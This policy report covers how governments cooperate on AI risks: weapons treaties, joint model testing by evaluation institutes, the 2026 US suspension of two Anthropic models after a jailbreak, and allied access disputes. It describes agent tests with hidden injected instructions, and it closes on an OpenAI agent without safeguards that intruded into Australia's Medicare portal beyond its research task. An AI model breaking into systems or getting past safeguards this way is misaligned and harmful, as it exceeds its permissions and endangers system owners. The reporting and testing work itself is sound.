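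The part of the draft most relevant to AI is a scientific advisory mechanism. Experts serving as individuals would review new developments and report to the member states every year, and temporary groups could study particular subjects. IAP, a network of science academies, tried out the idea in Trieste in February 2024, when 38 experts from 32 countries examined what AI means for the convention and called for continuous review. If governments create an official body, it could start work on AI almost immediately.

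Governments may fail to coordinate on biological weapons because the BWC working group decides by consensus. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least provisionally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but no part counts until the whole text is agreed. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and the United States had its own reservations, for example about who may contribute to a fund for international cooperation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had already said in Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'* that diplomats move very slowly while science advances quickly. He was also concerned that if the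 2027 conference only starts new processes and doesn't put decisions into effect, members may have to wait for the next one in 2032.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called the announcement unexpected. No plan followed for more than two months. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested at a lunchtime event for delegates in Geneva that AI could help countries complete the voluntary reports they exchange under the convention, flag worrying research and improve checks on DNA orders. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a veteran observer of the talks, notes that DiNanno mentioned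 verification only in his last paragraph and did not link it to AI. The uses he listed are sensible, but they would help governments implement the convention at home and would not detect a government that was violating it.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW is in a much stronger position because it has inspectors, laboratories and a duty to check what countries declare about their chemical industries. Its working group on AI had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. The European Union and the United States helped pay for it, and China hosted its second meeting in Shanghai, so countries that rarely cooperate on AI did so under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

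The working group published its report in March 2026, with 16 recommendations. Several deal with misuse. The group wants the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as someone making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason or sending unusual queries to software that plans how to make compounds. It also wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell such software, paying particular attention to those that don't check who their users are, and to warn the companies of the risks. Other recommendations cover training for member states and pairing countries experienced in AI with those that are not.

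Much of the report is about how the OPCW should use AI, for example to read declarations, train inspectors and identify unknown substances. These uses will probably help inspectors more than they hinder attackers. The OPCW can approach software companies, but the treaty's duties fall on governments, so a warning list will protect people only where a national authority has the staff to act on it. To prepare for new threats, the experts also want the OPCW to explore using AI to map chemicals that resemble known warfare agents. That map would be valuable to an attacker if it leaked.

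In October a US defence official, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, told a conference in London that highly capable AI, automated chemistry and drones were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers to chemical weapon acquisition and use", as reported in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. The same month Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, criticised the United States for halting its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. At the OPCW's annual conference in November, Britain said that AI could change "the nature and prevalence of the threat we face". But the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* gives far more space to Russia, which Britain called the gravest threat to the convention. That priority is understandable,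 because Russia has used chemical weapons without needing AI.

### Nuclear inspections, export lists and DNA orders

Other arrangements focus on physical goods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). At the symposium in Vienna in November, the agency's head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, asked governments and industry to help keep the system resilient. Xinhua's account doesn't mention AI misuse. But the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, so seals and cameras provide much of the protection against someone using AI to help build a bomb,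 whether or not they were designed for that.

Chemical and biological equipment is harder to control, since most of it has ordinary uses. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement in which governments keep common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that exporters need a licence to sell abroad. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, each decide on their own licences (Australia Group, 2026). They met in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that they discussed the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, including AI, and updated their control lists, but it didn't say that any update concerned AI.

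Export control lists still matter with AI, because someone with perfect instructions for a weapon still needs the goods to make it. The lists work poorly for the instructions themselves, because customs officers have nothing to stop when a person abroad asks a model a question. They also cause resentment. In the biological weapons talks, some importing countries want a way to challenge export refusals, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. This dispute has lasted for decades and is one reason the text being negotiated in Geneva remains unfinished.

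Gene-synthesis screening is a newer control. Under screening, companies that make DNA to order for laboratories around the world check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This is a natural place to stop misuse of AI in biology, because a design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into a physical molecule. But customers can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Newer desktop machines also let laboratories make DNA themselves, so the manufacturers of those machines would have to take part. DiNanno put better screening on the American list in Geneva, and experts from China and the United States have jointly recommended that governments adopt screening rules.

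### Why this cooperation is less visible than on cyber

The Five Eyes cyber agencies publish what they know about an attack because thousands of operators need it to protect themselves. A warning about biological weapons has far fewer readers who could act on it. A software company can patch a flaw and then describe it, but no patch exists for human vulnerability to a disease. If a government announced that a specific AI model was good at helping with a particular step in a biological attack, it would be telling attackers which model to use.

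The tests are sensitive too. To check whether a model gives dangerous help, examiners need questions about the difficult parts of making a weapon and someone who knows the right answers. Anyone who read the questions could learn which parts matter. Developers could also train a model on published questions, deliberately or not, and its score would then mean little. So governments and companies tend to publish their conclusions without the evidence. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised to publish only their non-sensitive findings.

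Few states have the expertise to assess these risks. Only a handful have designed nuclear weapons, and they keep the details secret even from close allies. Any country can employ virologists, but not many have biological defence specialists who understand AI and are cleared to see intelligence. A government without such people can't check another's findings and has to decide whether to trust them. Governments therefore tend to cooperate in pairs or small groups that already share secrets.

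Secrecy may also distort the public evidence. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks and approved publication. The trial's result was fairly reassuring. A board might well have hesitated to approve a trial in which AI had tripled the novices' success, so published studies could make models look safer than secret ones do. Governments with access to classified results may know that the risks are greater than the published studies suggest, but outsiders can't tell.

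Officials occasionally reveal a little about this coordination. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum, an annual conference in Qatar. LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI* reports that she said MI6 was tracking potentially catastrophic risks "with many partners", including the risk that AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or their development. She didn't name the partners or say what they had found. She didn't list nuclear or radiological weapons, which fits the view that AI adds less to those risks.

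Metreweli also urged developers to let independent evaluators test their models, saying that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", according to Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). She compared the 2 trillion dollars that companies spend on AI each year with the £80 million budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026). The comparison is rhetorical, since most of that money pays for data centres and testing will never cost as much, but a small institute can examine only a limited number of models and domains. She also thought Britain and China could agree to set up crisis hotlines and tell each other about incidents.

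### Unofficial dialogues

Experts can discuss some of these questions more freely than diplomats because what experts say doesn't commit their governments. INHR, an organisation with an office in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run a dialogue among retired generals, diplomats and specialists from countries including China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The dialogue deals mainly with military AI, but in May 2024 it set up a working group on AI and biology.

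The result, INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, contains 20 proposals. The experts advise governments to focus first on harms that could affect the whole world, to test both general models and models trained on biological data, and to consider limits on releasing the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. They also recommend that each government name one office as its contact point for the others, and that tests use harmless substitutes so that nobody creates a dangerous organism to find out whether a model could help make one. Hong and colleagues used such substitutes in their trial.

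Fifteen organisations endorsed the text, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS did not, because it does not make institutional endorsements. The recommendations don't necessarily reflect every participant's view, but Chinese and American institutions endorsed the same detailed list, including the rules on DNA orders.

This is far from government policy, as official talks show. The experts praised the Tianjin guidelines, a scientists' code of conduct named after a Chinese city, as a useful precedent for preventing misuse without blocking research. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence in the Geneva draft that mentioned them. China replied that it had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and would go no further. The disagreement was probably more about who would get the credit than about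 the content.

### A narrow agreement on AI and biological weapons

Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which would avoid many of these disputes. Xinhua reported that he also proposed systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier models and check whether others kept their commitments.

The Biological Weapons Convention already bans using AI to develop biological weapons, because its general purpose criterion covers every tool. A separate agreement repeating the ban might even suggest that the convention had a gap. A new agreement would therefore have to go further. It could, for instance, oblige governments to make developers test models for biological risks before release, or require DNA companies to screen their orders. The convention doesn't spell out such duties. They would also broaden the agreement and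 make it harder to sign, especially for governments that promote open-weight models or dislike regulation.

Verification is the more serious problem. Inspectors have always struggled with biology because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI makes this harder because a government could run a model on its own closed computers, where outsiders would see nothing. Amodei's verification systems could measure what a model can do, but a model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a weapon, so these tests wouldn't show how anyone has used it.

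Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that the American plan to use AI can't create a verification regime that the convention's members haven't agreed to, though AI could improve how they collect and compare information. Delegates in Geneva still dispute whether any future checks should be legally binding and which parts of the convention they should cover.

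The objection applies most to governments that cheat and less to terrorists and lone attackers, who mostly depend on commercial models, DNA suppliers and other businesses that a government can inspect. A state could verify, without entering a military laboratory, that a foreign developer had tested its model and kept its safeguards on. Open-weight models would remain a gap, since the developer can't see what users do with them. An agreement limited to private misuse would be easier to check and would address the danger that uplift studies measure. It would do nothing about secret state programmes, which have produced the largest biological arsenals in history.

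Members of the Biological Weapons Convention broadly agree that the 2027 conference should create a working group on compliance and verification, open to all members, where governments could discuss these risks. The text that would set it up could still be dropped at the session that opens in Geneva on 7 December.

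## How do governments test models together, and what happens when access is cut?

Nine countries and the European Union test AI models together through a network of their evaluation institutes. Their published tests have dealt more with testing methods than with dangers, and no report mentions an unreleased model. Testing before release depends on separate arrangements between a government and a developer. Most leading developers are American, so the US government can interrupt these arrangements, as it did in 2026.

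### The network of institutes

The institutes first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after governments at the Seoul summit agreed to link them. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

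The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links those changes to a turn towards national security. The network's new name is more technical, probably because the Trump administration can work with Europeans on measurement without endorsing their wider views on AI risk.

The network can't make a developer hand over a model or oblige a member to act on a test result. Its specialists try to agree on how to test models. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, members already agree that evaluators should state a test's purpose beforehand, describe the test well enough for others to repeat it and report how uncertain the results are. They have not settled how much evaluators should disclose when their methods could help someone reproduce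 a dangerous capability.

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators. NAAIMES (2026), named after the network's new initials, includes advice on running an evaluation, tracking the results and debugging. It also covers elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will focus on agents next.

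### Three joint tests

By November 2026 the members had published three joint exercises, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore and UK |
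| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Names withheld |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a knowledge test in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking |
| CBRN | No | No | No |

The institutes used the first exercise to try out their methods, so they chose an open-weight model and familiar benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Testing the same model on a set of school maths problems, the American team measured 96.4% correct answers, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams exchanged code, read one another's transcripts and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After they aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International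 Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

A second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about short texts, including some questions that the text doesn't answer. The institutes scored it with the F1 measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answer that is correct and R is the share of the correct answer that the model gave. A high score requires both to be high. The UK measured 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. This time the scores differed because of the instructions given to the model, not because of a mistake. The US institute had refined its instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave basic instructions.

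Two governments may agree on a capability threshold, a test score above which a model needs extra safeguards. If one of them puts less work into its tests, it is likely to record a lower score, so the same model can exceed the threshold in one country but not in the other.

In the second exercise, members checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They prepared 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts, an AI model graded the responses, and speakers of each language reviewed the grades. The automatic results looked broadly similar across languages, but the reviewers found errors in several, particularly Telugu and Farsi. They also found that people can grade the same answer differently even with a detailed guide. In the hacking part, the UK ran 40 tasks ten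 times each in English and in Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. Agreeing on software and instructions beforehand saved the teams time at the end, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members gave the agents simulated tools, such as file readers and messaging programs, so that no agent could do real damage. Some users asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Some requests were careless, such as asking the agent to post a batch of tweets when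 one of them contained a password.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks had changed. A failure didn't always mean the agent had done harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the careless-request tasks, if it could not use the tools. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient, so institutes can't yet leave the grading to them.

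For the hacking part of the third exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on public benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. One model did worse as they raised its temperature, which makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, and a tester who didn't read the transcripts would have blamed the models for those failures.

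None of the three exercises covered CBRN weapons, probably because of the secrecy around such tests. In a paper connected with the network's work, Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but for withholding sensitive CBRN and hacking datasets. Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission are outside the Five Eyes, and neither Britain nor the United States seems likely to send all of them test questions about nerve agents.

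The United States co-led the first exercise and contributed analysis to the second, but it did not participate in the third, though it remains a member of the network. Members have not published another joint test since, and AI has advanced a great deal, so these exercises reveal little about what current models can do. They are useful because they show governments why two competent teams can get different scores.

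Adan and colleagues studied who did what in the three exercises. The institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by annotating results and later designed tasks, writing ten on fraud for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. France and South Korea ran variations of the fraud tests. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test doesn't give a country the means to run its own. Britain has far more staff and money than Kenya, but it found out in 2026 that it also depended on others for the models themselves.

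### What two-country arrangements add

Two governments can share model access and secret findings that a group of ten can't. In April 2024 the UK and the United States agreed to test advanced models jointly, share model access and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. By October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported working with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers gave the institutes deep access to their systems for this work. In the network's exercises, by contrast, members mostly tested models that anyone could download.

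Britain's arrangement with Canada is more modest. The two countries announced a partnership between their institutes in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. They promised to work on technical standards that both can use and to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and new risks. They will also share information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes channels are probably the most useful part, because a British tester who finds something alarming can pass it to a Canadian colleague without publishing it. More than two years after their first agreement, the two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

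Britain and Canada can't solve the access problem through their partnership, because neither government controls the American developers. If Britain tests a model under a confidential agreement with its developer, it may also need the developer's permission to share its findings with Canada.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US government was expanding its own testing before the dispute with its allies began. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that he had postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the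 government's review period from 90 days to 30.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who may get the model well before the public does. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences early. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and it doesn't mention allied governments or their testing institutes.

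### Two Anthropic models go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's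 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Until then, Washington had mainly restricted the export of AI chips.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributed the order to a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

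Britain's AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, and it had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June. This did not get Britain an exemption from the ban. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had lobbied for one, and that a source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone.

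The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were approved. Global News had reported around 22 June that Canada's government was using Mythos 5, and Anthropic's account doesn't explain how that was possible. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July. The ban had lasted 18 days. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government.

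To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the US government quick notice of serious jailbreaks, computing power for official tests, and early access to models that significantly advance national security capabilities. Anthropic described the arrangement as a possible template for global coordination but made no such promises to other countries.

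The government kept its influence over releases afterwards. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers in late June because the government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government did not issue an export order in that case.

### British testers lose access and regain it

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. It was reportedly the first major model that a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, though comparable American bodies received it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* also says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing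 the older Mythos 5 that month after long talks.

At that point this could still have been one company's decision, since AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had not stopped AISI from testing Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release. The official may have meant only that US authorities test first, which would still allow AISI to test a model before its launch.

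On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as a resumption after the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States. Ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access, and Narayan did not list all the models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

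The announcement applied to Britain only. Japan, Canada, France and the other foreign members of the network got no public assurance.

Events since then have shown the value of this access. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed "Zero Energy", its hardest simulated attack on a company network, which it had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in a little over five hours without human help, on AISI's first attempt to use the test. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the models carried out original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before. Real attackers could find such an attack harder, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards. AISI nevertheless called the result a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

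TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC used the findings to warn British organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. An institute without early access would have had to wait for the launch or rely on the company's claims. But AISI published its findings about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, so companies outside government didn't get the warning before the launch.

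### What became of "trusted partners"?

American allies had hoped for a general solution since June. On 15 June, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian, representatives of several countries suggested to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, a "trusted partners" scheme that would have let allied countries, or particular companies in them, use the strongest American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reports that the allies argued better models would help them build stronger defences against rivals, mainly China.

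The talks were exploratory and ended without agreement. The US executive order had already used the phrase for organisations that developers and officials choose together. Under that definition, allies would be asking to join a list that Washington controls. They wanted something closer to a standing right of access, which would protect them from the next sudden order. In August, the five security ministers in Sydney committed only to work with industry on "timely access".

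Allies have since obtained access case by case. Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries through Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Commission negotiated with Anthropic for Mythos and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Britain regained early testing through talks with Washington. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to apply similar controls together, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Allies would then have to enforce the same restrictions on their own companies and users. No general scheme had appeared by early December.

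The case-by-case approach lets Washington admit a hospital or a cyber agency without admitting a whole country, and respond if a partner handles a model carelessly. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, so a company can't plan a product or a defence around a model.

### The American case

US officials want to examine each powerful model and secure American systems before they share it with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A model that finds software flaws quickly is most dangerous in the weeks before defenders fix them, and every organisation that holds it is another place from which it could be stolen. Testers are a special risk because they often use versions with the safeguards turned off. Any government with such models would probably secure its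 own networks first.

The interruptions were also short. The June ban lasted less than three weeks, and Britain announced the return of its testing about three weeks after reports of the September request. The allies kept access to older models. But three weeks is a long time for network defenders, because attackers now often exploit a flaw by the day it is disclosed. In *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Chatham House noted that the June order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

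The security argument is weaker for June than for September. Almost all the public evidence about the June jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play it down, and the government has published none. A ban on foreigners was also a strange response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the same method. The government may have chosen export controls because they were the quickest legal tool available. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nobody outside the government can tell how much that dispute influenced the order.

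The September request had a clearer rationale and did less damage, because it delayed a few testers and did not affect ordinary users. But the United States may lose a second opinion. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", says AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If AISI finds a weakness before launch, American users benefit too.

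Some analysts expect the United States to go further. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The published tests give little support to that suspicion because they include no judgment on whether any model is fit for release. But many of the network's members regulate AI at home, and the EU has told Washington that its laws are not up for negotiation.

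### The allies' case

The allies' main complaint is that one order from a foreign government can remove tools they have come to need. The New World quotes Al Carns, a Labour member of the British parliament, as saying that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. It also quotes the French politician Gabriel Attal comparing Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran can close to oil shipping. Carns's examples are a little strained, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, and hospitals can't have relied on it much. But the danger would grow with time. If a government had used such a model for a year to search its own systems for flaws, a sudden ban would stop the search and leave staff without the habits or software to replace the model.

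Two British government pilots have used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in official systems, and ministers plan to expand this work. The work does not all depend on one model, and Anthropic's tests suggest that weaker models can do much of it. The allies' loss in June was therefore only partial. They would be much worse off if Washington restricted several developers at once, which it could do because the strongest alternatives to Anthropic's models also come from American companies.

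A government that can't use a model may fall behind in productivity or defence. Losing access for testing is a separate problem, because the government then doesn't know what attackers will soon be able to do. Attackers may still get the model through stolen accounts, or get a comparable one from another developer a few months later.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make testing mandatory. A British law could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain. But if the US government forbade the company to share the model, the company couldn't obey both governments and might stay out of the British market, leaving Britain without the tests or the model.

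### Could allies build their own models?

The obvious reply to the allies' complaints is that they should build their own AI. Trump has said that Europe is "losing their way entrepreneurially". Some allied governments partly agree that they should build more themselves. Britain's technology secretary wrote in the newsletter UK Sovereign AI that access to advanced AI is as strategically significant as access to energy or ammunition. Britain is investing £1.6 billion in its own capabilities, with £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan.

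That is roughly a thousandth of the 2 trillion dollars that companies spend on AI each year, according to the MI6 chief. A government could spend all of it on one model and still finish behind American developers, which would have improved their own models by then. Several allies together might afford a serious attempt, and they could build on Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. But they would have to agree on where to build the model and who controls it, and they would probably still need American chips, which Washington already controls.

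Allies may not need to match the frontier. A year-old model can search for flaws, summarise intelligence and help write patches, and if an ally runs it on its own computers, no foreign government can switch it off. Allies could also download an open-weight model, but many of the strongest are Chinese. A defence ministry would hesitate to rely on a Chinese model, though running it on a closed network would reduce the risk. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments are concluding they should use American systems where they can and "build around" what they can't.

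Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend a similar mixture for mid-sized countries, advising them to invest only in the AI capability they can afford, particularly in training people, and to keep paying for basic security. They also want governments to record the loss of access as a national risk and to negotiate guarantees with each other, because commercial contracts didn't protect anyone in June. Such a guarantee would be an improvement if it required notice before a cut-off and kept named defenders connected. But the Trump administration would have to sign it, and a later order could override it.

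Domestic models would do little for testing. AISI could study a British model closely without learning what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. Attackers can use models from any country, so testers need access to the strongest in the world, not only their own country's. The allies would still need early access to American models even if they built good ones themselves.

AISI may therefore be Britain's best bargaining tool. Developers get free work from some of the most experienced testers in any government, and US agencies get results they can compare with their own. But McBride calls any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The American agencies could hire enough people by then to manage alone. Most other members of the network have smaller institutes and can offer Washington much less in return for access.

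## How do governments warn one another about AI incidents?

Governments have no common system for warning one another about AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or unauthorised access. Their cyber agencies pass on some warnings through channels designed for reporting attacks by human hackers. Otherwise, governments depend on the developer or the press to learn of incidents. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have agreed only to explore a shared mechanism.

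Without such a mechanism, governments can learn of incidents late. In an Australian case, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026, and the company told the government twelve weeks later.

### The Medicare portal breach, step by step

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which is responsible for it, has a portal where researchers look up general statistics, such as the cost and use of medicines. In June, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and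 text messages tabled in parliament.

The agent found that anyone could send instructions to the portal's server through its public reporting page, without an account or password, and the server would carry them out. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the intrusion, so no alert system could have passed on a warning.

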